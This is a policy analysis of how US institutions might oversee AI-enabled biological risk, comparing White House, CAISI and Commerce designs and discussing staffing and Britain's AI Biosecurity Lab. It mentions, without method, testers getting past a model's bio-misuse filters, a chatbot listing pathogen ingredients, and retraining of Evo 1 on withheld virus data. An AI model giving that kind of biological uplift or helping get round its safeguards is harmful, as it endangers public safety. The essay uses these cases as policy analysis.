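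The administration has started creating new routes into government, mainly for AI and cyber specialists. In its June memorandum on AI and national security, it told the federal personnel office to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a pool of outside AI experts vetted in advance, which could shorten the wait for clearances. The June order also expands cybersecurity hiring through Tech Force, which brings technologists into government for limited periods. Horizon announced its own "rapid response" fellowship for AI security that month. Any of these programs could recruit a biologist, but Horizon's descriptions of them don't mention biology.

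Friedrichs was lead author of a February 2026 CSIS report, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026), that recommends new legal authorities so that government and industry can build "a technically skilled biodefense workforce".

### Moves between government, companies and research groups

Few people understand AI, biology and the workings of government, so the same names turn up in different organizations.

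| Person | Government work | Work outside government |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Led technology and national security work in Biden's White House | Became president of RAND in 2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Led the NSC's technology staff under Biden | Joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on national security policy |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Joined Anthropic in 2025 |
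| Michael Kratsios | Chief technology officer in Trump's first term; OSTP director since 2025 | Executive at Scale AI, a data company that serves AI developers, between the two |
| Dean Ball | OSTP adviser who worked on the 2025 AI Action Plan | Foundation for American Innovation, which later helped organize the open letter on DNA screening |
| Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall | Biden's homeland security adviser | Leads Harvard's project on biosecurity and AI |
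| Raj Panjabi | Led the NSC biodefence directorate | Member of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense |

Former officials often regroup in this way after an election. Beth Cameron and Ashish Jha, who coordinated Biden's COVID-19 response, are contributing authors of the Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. The report makes their experience available to anyone who reads it, but the current White House may not want to, since most of these authors worked for Trump's opponents.

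The case for such moves is that the government can't train these specialists quickly or match what AI companies pay. Horizon calls expertise in both AI and a security field "extremely scarce and valuable". Horizon places people in these jobs, so it has an interest in saying this, but White House staffing in 2025 suggests it is right. Federal News Network's October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise.

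Moves in the other direction can help too. Someone who has worked at the NSC knows which agency a company should call when it finds a suspicious customer, and what evidence that agency can use. Outsiders can also sometimes explain a danger better than officials can. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a small black box to a briefing with White House officials. A chatbot had given him the recipe for its contents, a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly.

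Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, had also tested Anthropic's models for biological risks. He knew the models well because of that work, but it is also a reason someone might want a second opinion. His demonstration showed that a chatbot could name the ingredients, but not that a beginner could assemble them, which proved to be the hard part in the later laboratory trials.

People like Chhabra raise the concern that an official who expects to work for an AI company will go easy on it. Chhabra led the NSC's technology staff when Biden signed the October 2024 memorandum, which made the AI Safety Institute the main government contact for companies such as Anthropic. There's no public evidence that a future job influenced his work, and the memorandum treated the big developers alike. However, the rules on officials taking such jobs are fairly weak. Federal law bars former senior officials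 from lobbying their old agency for at least a year but lets them advise their new employer behind the scenes immediately.

While running RAND, Matheny was also a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board. He stepped down as a trustee in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. That month, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft the reporting requirements in Biden's AI order, which included the special threshold for biological models. It also reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy was also an important early funder of Horizon.

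Critics saw a wealthy donor buying influence over AI policy. The requirements put a burden on AI companies, Anthropic included, so they are poor evidence that RAND was helping the industry. The more convincing criticism is that funding affects which experts are available. A foundation that believes AI could cause a catastrophe will tend to fund people who take that idea seriously. When the White House later looks for specialists to borrow, many of them will share the funder's priorities, even if they are all honest and nobody tells them what to write. Disclosure forms don't reveal this effect. The remedy would be to draw on people with other backgrounds, such as the historians of weapons programmes who doubt that AI matters much.

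The Trump administration has a similar problem. The outside science advisers writing the task force's biosecurity report belong to a council that David Sacks co-chairs, and its members include the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. All three know the AI industry extremely well and have a great deal of money in it. If the report recommends only light controls on biological models, readers will wonder whether those financial interests influenced it.

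A salaried government specialist would have fewer of these ties, though they would also have opinions and career plans. Cost isn't much of an obstacle. Friedrichs' team estimated that doing everything in OPPR's statute would cost about $6.8 million, less than half of what Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023.

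## Where should responsibility for AI-enabled biological risk sit?

Nobody in the federal government can both judge whether an AI model is biologically dangerous and make its developer delay release. Most recent proposals call for more White House biosecurity staff, but they differ on who should have power over AI companies. The best arrangement on paper is probably a CAISI with legal powers, which only Congress could grant, backed by a senior White House official who can settle disputes between departments.

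Whoever is responsible for AI-enabled biological risk needs to be able to reach the president quickly, understand both AI and biology, have some legal power over companies, have access to classified intelligence, and remain in place after an election. The ratings below are judgments based on how existing offices have worked and what each proposal would change.

| Design | Access to the president | Technical skill | Legal power over companies | Access to secrets | Survival after an election |
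|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security adviser in charge | Excellent | Depends on borrowed staff | None directly | Excellent | Poor |
| Fully staffed OPPR | Good if the president trusts the director | Good on outbreaks, thin on AI | None | Fair | Good for the office, poor for its staff |
| Biosafety and biosecurity body at Commerce | Poor | Good on laboratories | Strong over laboratories, if Congress agrees | Fair | Good, if Congress creates it by law |
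| CAISI as technical lead | Poor | Good on AI, with borrowed biologists | None now | Fair, through other agencies | Poor without a statute |
| Biotechnology coordination office | Fair | Good on the biotechnology industry | None | Fair | Good, if Congress creates it by law |
| Departments with light coordination | Uneven | Excellent but scattered | Mostly over laboratories and exports | Uneven | Good for the departments, poor for the coordinator |

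### Putting the White House in charge

The Atlantic Council wants Trump to put the national security adviser in charge of biodefence, with more NSC staff and an updated national strategy. It also asks the president and the NSC to make biological threats a stated priority, which would help intelligence agencies assign more people to collect and analyse information about them. An official in a health or commerce office would find it much harder to redirect intelligence work.

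The adviser's main weakness is a lack of time. Biodefence competes with wars and diplomatic crises for attention, and Marco Rubio is doing the job while also running the State Department. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton of the AI task force leads AI policy, so an adviser in charge of biodefence would have to work out with him which of them handled a dangerous model.

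Paul Friedrichs, OPPR's first director, and a CSIS working group propose a more ambitious version. *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs, 2026) calls for a White House Office of Biopreparedness, a senior directorate inside the NSC with "budget integration authority" like that of the director of national intelligence, who combines many agencies' budgets into one. The office would give Congress a single plan for all biodefence spending and review the country's vaccines and drugs every year. This would address a weakness of both OPPR and the Biden-era directorate, neither of which had any control over departments' budgets.

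Friedrichs' group would put the new office inside the NSC, even though he had run the separate one, OPPR. But the NSC answers to Congress much less than OPPR does, and lawmakers may not want to hand influence over billions of dollars to people they can't easily question. A president could also close an ordinary NSC directorate without asking Congress, as happened in 2018, so lawmakers would have to write the new office into law to protect it.

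The alternative is to staff OPPR fully. This requires no new law, but it does require a president willing to fill up to 25 posts and a budget of about $6.8 million, the figure Friedrichs' team once estimated. A few of those posts could go to people who understand AI. Outsiders can also request the office's records, which matters if the government makes contested decisions about what the public may ask a chatbot.

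OPPR would still have no power over companies and very little over departments. The Atlantic Council also objects that creating a separate OPPR divided pandemic preparedness from the rest of biodefence. This is a particular problem for AI-enabled threats, because officials may not know for weeks whether an outbreak is natural, and they shouldn't have to settle that before deciding which office is in charge.

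### The biotechnology coordination office

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to study the industry, wants a National Biotechnology Coordination Office. According to NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process*, Representative Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, submitted the plan as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with bipartisan co-sponsors. The office would coordinate federal work on biotechnology research, regulation, training and national security. Under the amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026), the president would run the wider initiative through the Executive Office of the President. This would give the office better access to senior officials than a unit deep inside a department has.

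The office's purpose is mostly to help the industry grow. The text lists economic productivity and competitiveness alongside national security, and NSCEB expects the office to streamline regulation that holds back innovation, for example in treating rare diseases. That work is useful, and the people doing it would know which safety rules waste researchers' time. But officials whose success depends on removing obstacles would be under pressure to approve a model too soon. It makes more sense for the office to advise on such decisions than to make them.

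### Two different jobs for the Commerce Department

Friedrichs' group also wants an "empowered, unitary entity" for biosafety and biosecurity in the Commerce Department, an idea it takes from NSCEB. The group complains that no single body oversees biological laboratories now. The entity's staff would write standards, train laboratory workers, collect reports of accidents and security breaches, and "interrupt irresponsible research". They could oversee any laboratory that works with germs that could cause a pandemic in people, or a comparable disaster in cattle or wheat.

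This would improve laboratory safety but do less to make AI models safer. For that, the group wants Congress to require OSTP to work with leading AI companies on safety practices. OSTP can convene the companies, but it can't punish one that ignores what they agreed. If a chatbot helped someone make a mistake in a laboratory, one body would investigate the laboratory, while OSTP would have to persuade the developer to change the chatbot.

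CAISI, also in the Commerce Department, already tests models. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that it also evaluate biological design tools, including noncommercial ones, with help from TRAINS, the group of specialists from other agencies. That would cover many of the free tools published by universities, which CAISI's agreements with companies leave out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends that CAISI start with pandemic-scale dangers, because nobody can test for every harmful thing a model might do.

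Sherwood-Randall and colleagues go furthest, in that they want Congress to turn CAISI into a regulator that could decide which models its rules cover, set risk thresholds, test models, review companies' safety arguments and fine companies that break the rules. Developers would have to test for biological misuse before release, keep the results and test again after major updates. They would also have to report dangerous abilities, failed safeguards and evidence of malicious use.

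The Harvard plan covers the largest general models and smaller ones with strong biological abilities. Unlike the threshold for biological models in Biden's 2023 order, it would consider a model's abilities as well as the amount of computing used to train it.

To get the necessary skills, CAISI could hire faster than normal federal rules allow and set pay individually. It would also have a "fusion cell", a team in which AI specialists work alongside staff from the health, energy and defence departments and the intelligence agencies. If an analyst knew that a terrorist group was stuck on a particular laboratory step, a tester on the team could check whether a new model would solve it.

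The most serious doubt about this plan is whether companies would stay as open with CAISI once it could fine them. They now hand over versions of their models without safeguards, partly because doing so has no bad consequences for them. Mandatory reporting would make up for some of the lost goodwill, but developers' lawyers might still ensure that CAISI got only what the law required. Policing companies would also be in tension with the Commerce Department's mission, which is largely to promote American business. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it was both promoting and policing nuclear power.

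### Leaving the work to the departments

The administration's current approach is much lighter. Nextgov reported that its July 2026 research policy, for example, leaves AI to OSTP's monitoring group. An administration official quoted in The Jerusalem Post called the commitment to addressing AI and biological safety "clear and ongoing" and cited more than a year of policy work.

A reasonable case can be made for leaving responsibility with the existing departments. They already have the scientists, laboratories and intelligence, and will still have them after the next election. A new regulator would take years to build and might write rules for models that were already two years old. But the existing departments may disagree, or none of them may have authority over a risk that worries them.

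Even supporters of a strong regulator would divide responsibility among several bodies. Besides the new CAISI, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a federal office for biological data, a biosecurity team in the health department with government-wide duties, a national institute to build AI for biological defence, and an emergency authority for clinical trials. They also want the NSC to restore senior oversight of the protocol that agencies follow when an outbreak's origin is unknown. These bodies would need a coordinator even more than the present ones do.

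### A warning five days before release

A hypothetical case shows how these designs would differ. A company plans to release a model on a Tuesday. The Thursday before, it gets the results of its own laboratory trial, in which 14 of 40 novices using the model made a harmless virus from scratch, compared with 3 of 40 using only the internet. The model's filters block most of the dangerous requests, but the company's testers got past them twice that week. The company reports all this to CAISI.

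*With light coordination*, CAISI asks biologists at the national laboratories to work through the weekend. They can read the trial's records and attack the filters, but they don't have time to repeat the trial, which took weeks. The early-access review that Trump ordered in June doesn't help because, as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out, it is voluntary and limited to cybersecurity.

State law adds limited obligations. California requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, but a test result from an unreleased model might not count as an incident. New York enacted a law in December 2025 that requires safeguards against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which includes biological weapons. That creates legal risk for the company, but no federal official has authority over the release.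 The company decides for itself by Monday night whether to release the model. It may well choose to wait, particularly if it expects the results to leak, but a rival's release the same week would make waiting harder.

*With the national security adviser in charge*, CAISI calls the NSC's senior director for biodefence on Thursday evening. The deputies meet on Saturday. Intelligence analysts tell them whether any known group is trying to do what the novices did, and health officials estimate how long a vaccine would take. On Sunday the adviser phones the company's chief executive and asks for a three-week delay, a request few chief executives would refuse.

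To compel a company to install safeguards, government lawyers would probably turn to the Defense Production Act. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that the president could use it to require safeguards that are known and technically feasible. A court might disagree, and the law came up for renewal in September 2026, so this option depends partly on Congress. It also depends on someone competent being available to respond. At the end of July 2025, that person would have been working part-time.

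*With CAISI as a regulator*, Thursday's call should be less of a surprise. The law would have required biological tests before release, so CAISI's staff would already know the model. The fusion cell would have intelligence analysts and health scientists working together. They could compare the results with a rule written months earlier, which is fairer to the company than a standard officials write over a weekend.

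CAISI might still be unable to stop the release. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list powers that include fines and referrals to other regulators, but not the power to block a model's release, although a rule about deployment could have the same effect. The size of the fine would therefore matter a great deal. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company could earn back within hours of releasing a popular model.

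A fully staffed OPPR would be most useful after Tuesday. Its director could ask the CDC which unusual infections doctors should look out for, and ask the committee that plans vaccine purchases whether the country has anything to counter the viruses a novice would be most likely to try. OPPR's statute gives the director no power to delay the model's release.

The regulator is best placed to decide whether this model is safe enough, because its staff would have the evidence and a rule to apply. Questions that no rule covers, such as what to do if a Chinese company is about to release a similar model that anyone can download, suit the NSC best, so neither body would do the whole job well.

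### Panjabi's triggers

In all these versions, officials lose time working out whether the result is bad enough to act on. Panjabi wants them to decide beforehand what would be bad enough. Writing in October 2026, he complained that the White House Accord leaves companies largely responsible for deciding when a risk has become serious. Bill Gates had recently warned that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including one for biological attacks. Panjabi thinks Gates is right, but says no action followed because nobody had decided in advance what to do when a threshold was crossed.

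He models his approach to AI on the rule his team used for bird flu in 2023, which he says kept them from dismissing a real emergency or escalating a false one. He proposes three triggers, each with an action.

| Trigger | Panjabi's paired action | Who might notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgment | Independent evaluators try to get dangerous help from models before release | CAISI, outside testers or the developer |
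| Someone orders an AI-generated "sequence of concern" from a DNA company or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems | DNA companies, automated laboratories and the FBI |
| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA companies, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers | Researchers running laboratory trials |

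Panjabi focuses on signs that knowledge is turning into practical laboratory ability, and a chatbot answering a dangerous question isn't on the list. This focus fits the evidence from the laboratory trials well.

The middle column is the weak part of the proposal. The bird flu trigger would have set off a response, but the government would have to take most of the AI actions beforehand to detect the AI trigger at all. Without independent testing, for instance, people outside the company might never learn that a novice had succeeded. Officials would still need to decide how to respond if they did learn of it, such as by pausing the release or warning DNA companies.

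They would also need numbers, because "substantially reduced" could mean that twice as many beginners succeed, or ten times as many. Even the largest laboratory trial so far was too small to detect a doubling reliably. A trigger set at that level could miss a real danger, and testers couldn't check it in the five days before a release. It would be more practical to run shorter tests of single laboratory steps all year and accept some false alarms.

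Finally, one team has to be responsible for the trigger. The bird flu rule worked because one team had agreed on it, could get data from emergency rooms and could reach the national security adviser that night. If CAISI, OSTP and the health department each watched for a different sign, a company could be close to all three triggers without anyone knowing about all three.

### Objections to central control

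Scientists worry that a powerful central office would slow useful research. They have already faced restrictions on AI tools. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, it at first let outside researchers use the model only through a website. After heavy criticism, the company let eligible noncommercial researchers run it themselves. A federal regulator would have less reason than a company to loosen its restrictions, because officials get blamed much more often for allowing a disaster than for delaying a cure.

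Supporters of regulation reply that they want to control very little. The Center for Health Security argues for weighing AI's benefits to health against a "narrow subset" of severe risks, an approach that would not affect most biologists. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would give accredited researchers faster access to sensitive data, and reward companies that exceed the safety rules with tax credits and some protection from lawsuits. They accept that compliance has costs. A single regulator could even save time if it replaced overlapping reviews by several agencies, though in practice new reviews are often added to the old ones.

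Some releases are also irreversible. Evo 1's developers left some virus data out of the AI model's DNA training data for safety. But they published the model's weights, and other researchers retrained it with the missing kind of data, which made it much better at predicting traits such as virulence. Delaying such a release by a few weeks has drawbacks, but officials can end the delay at any time.

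The second worry is that security officials would crowd out doctors. Suppose a strange pneumonia appears and the intelligence agencies suspect an attack. Doctors want to publish the germ's genetic sequence so that laboratories everywhere can make tests. The FBI wants to protect evidence, and the intelligence agencies want to protect their source. If a security official runs the meeting, those who favour secrecy start with an advantage. Trump's list of NSC members doesn't include the health secretary.

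Robert Kadlec, who led ASPR in Trump's first term, argues that the spread of high-containment laboratories and secretive state-linked research is a security problem as well as a medical one, according to a reading list from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He is surely right that doctors alone can't deal with a hostile government. That justifies including intelligence officials, but it doesn't show that they should have the last word on what hospitals are told.

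Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat both sides' interests as legitimate and see the NSC as the place to reconcile them. They propose agreeing before a crisis on rules for sharing data, and requiring senior officials from the health, defence and homeland security departments and the FBI to practise together, with the results published. They would also have CAISI consult health experts and send Congress anonymized lessons from its incident reports. These steps would help, provided someone with a medical background is senior enough to object when the rules get in the way.

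The third objection is that AI would draw attention away from natural outbreaks, which have done far more harm than biological attacks. COVID-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths, and the International Monetary Fund estimated that it cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. Biological attacks have been almost entirely absent, which CGSR's (2026) summary of the Livermore workshop says has "no good explanation". Ron Klain made a similar objection to the 2018 merger.

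In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, Nabi (2026) has nearly the opposite concern. He argues that Washington confuses pandemics with bioweapons, and that the next great threat may begin on a laptop. Recent experience partly supports him, since Ebola was bound to occupy most of the time of the two specialists who joined the White House in July 2026.

Much of the spending helps against both natural and engineered viruses. Wastewater testing can detect either kind, and a factory that can switch quickly between vaccines is useful against both. Staff time is harder to share. A central office would need some staff who work on AI and can't be reassigned when an outbreak starts, and others who keep working on outbreaks when a new AI model causes alarm. That division is possible with 25 specialists but not with two.

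### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain, by contrast, has chosen to start with an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Its government announced the organization, called the AI Biosecurity Lab, on October 24, 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million. The lab will work with Britain's public health, animal health and defence science agencies.

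The lab isn't a regulator, and the announcement gives it no say over whether a company may release a model. Its closest American equivalent would be the national institute that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to create. Because the lab is independent, a new prime minister should find it harder to remove its staff than a new president would find it to remove the staff of a White House directorate. The lab can also hire scientists without using the civil service hiring process.

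Its independence from the companies is less certain. They contribute up to two-thirds of the total as computing, credits for using their models, special access and technical support. The companies set the price of those credits, and the lab's scientists may come to depend on tools that the donors can change or withdraw. That matters less for designing vaccines than it would for judging whether the donors' models are safe.
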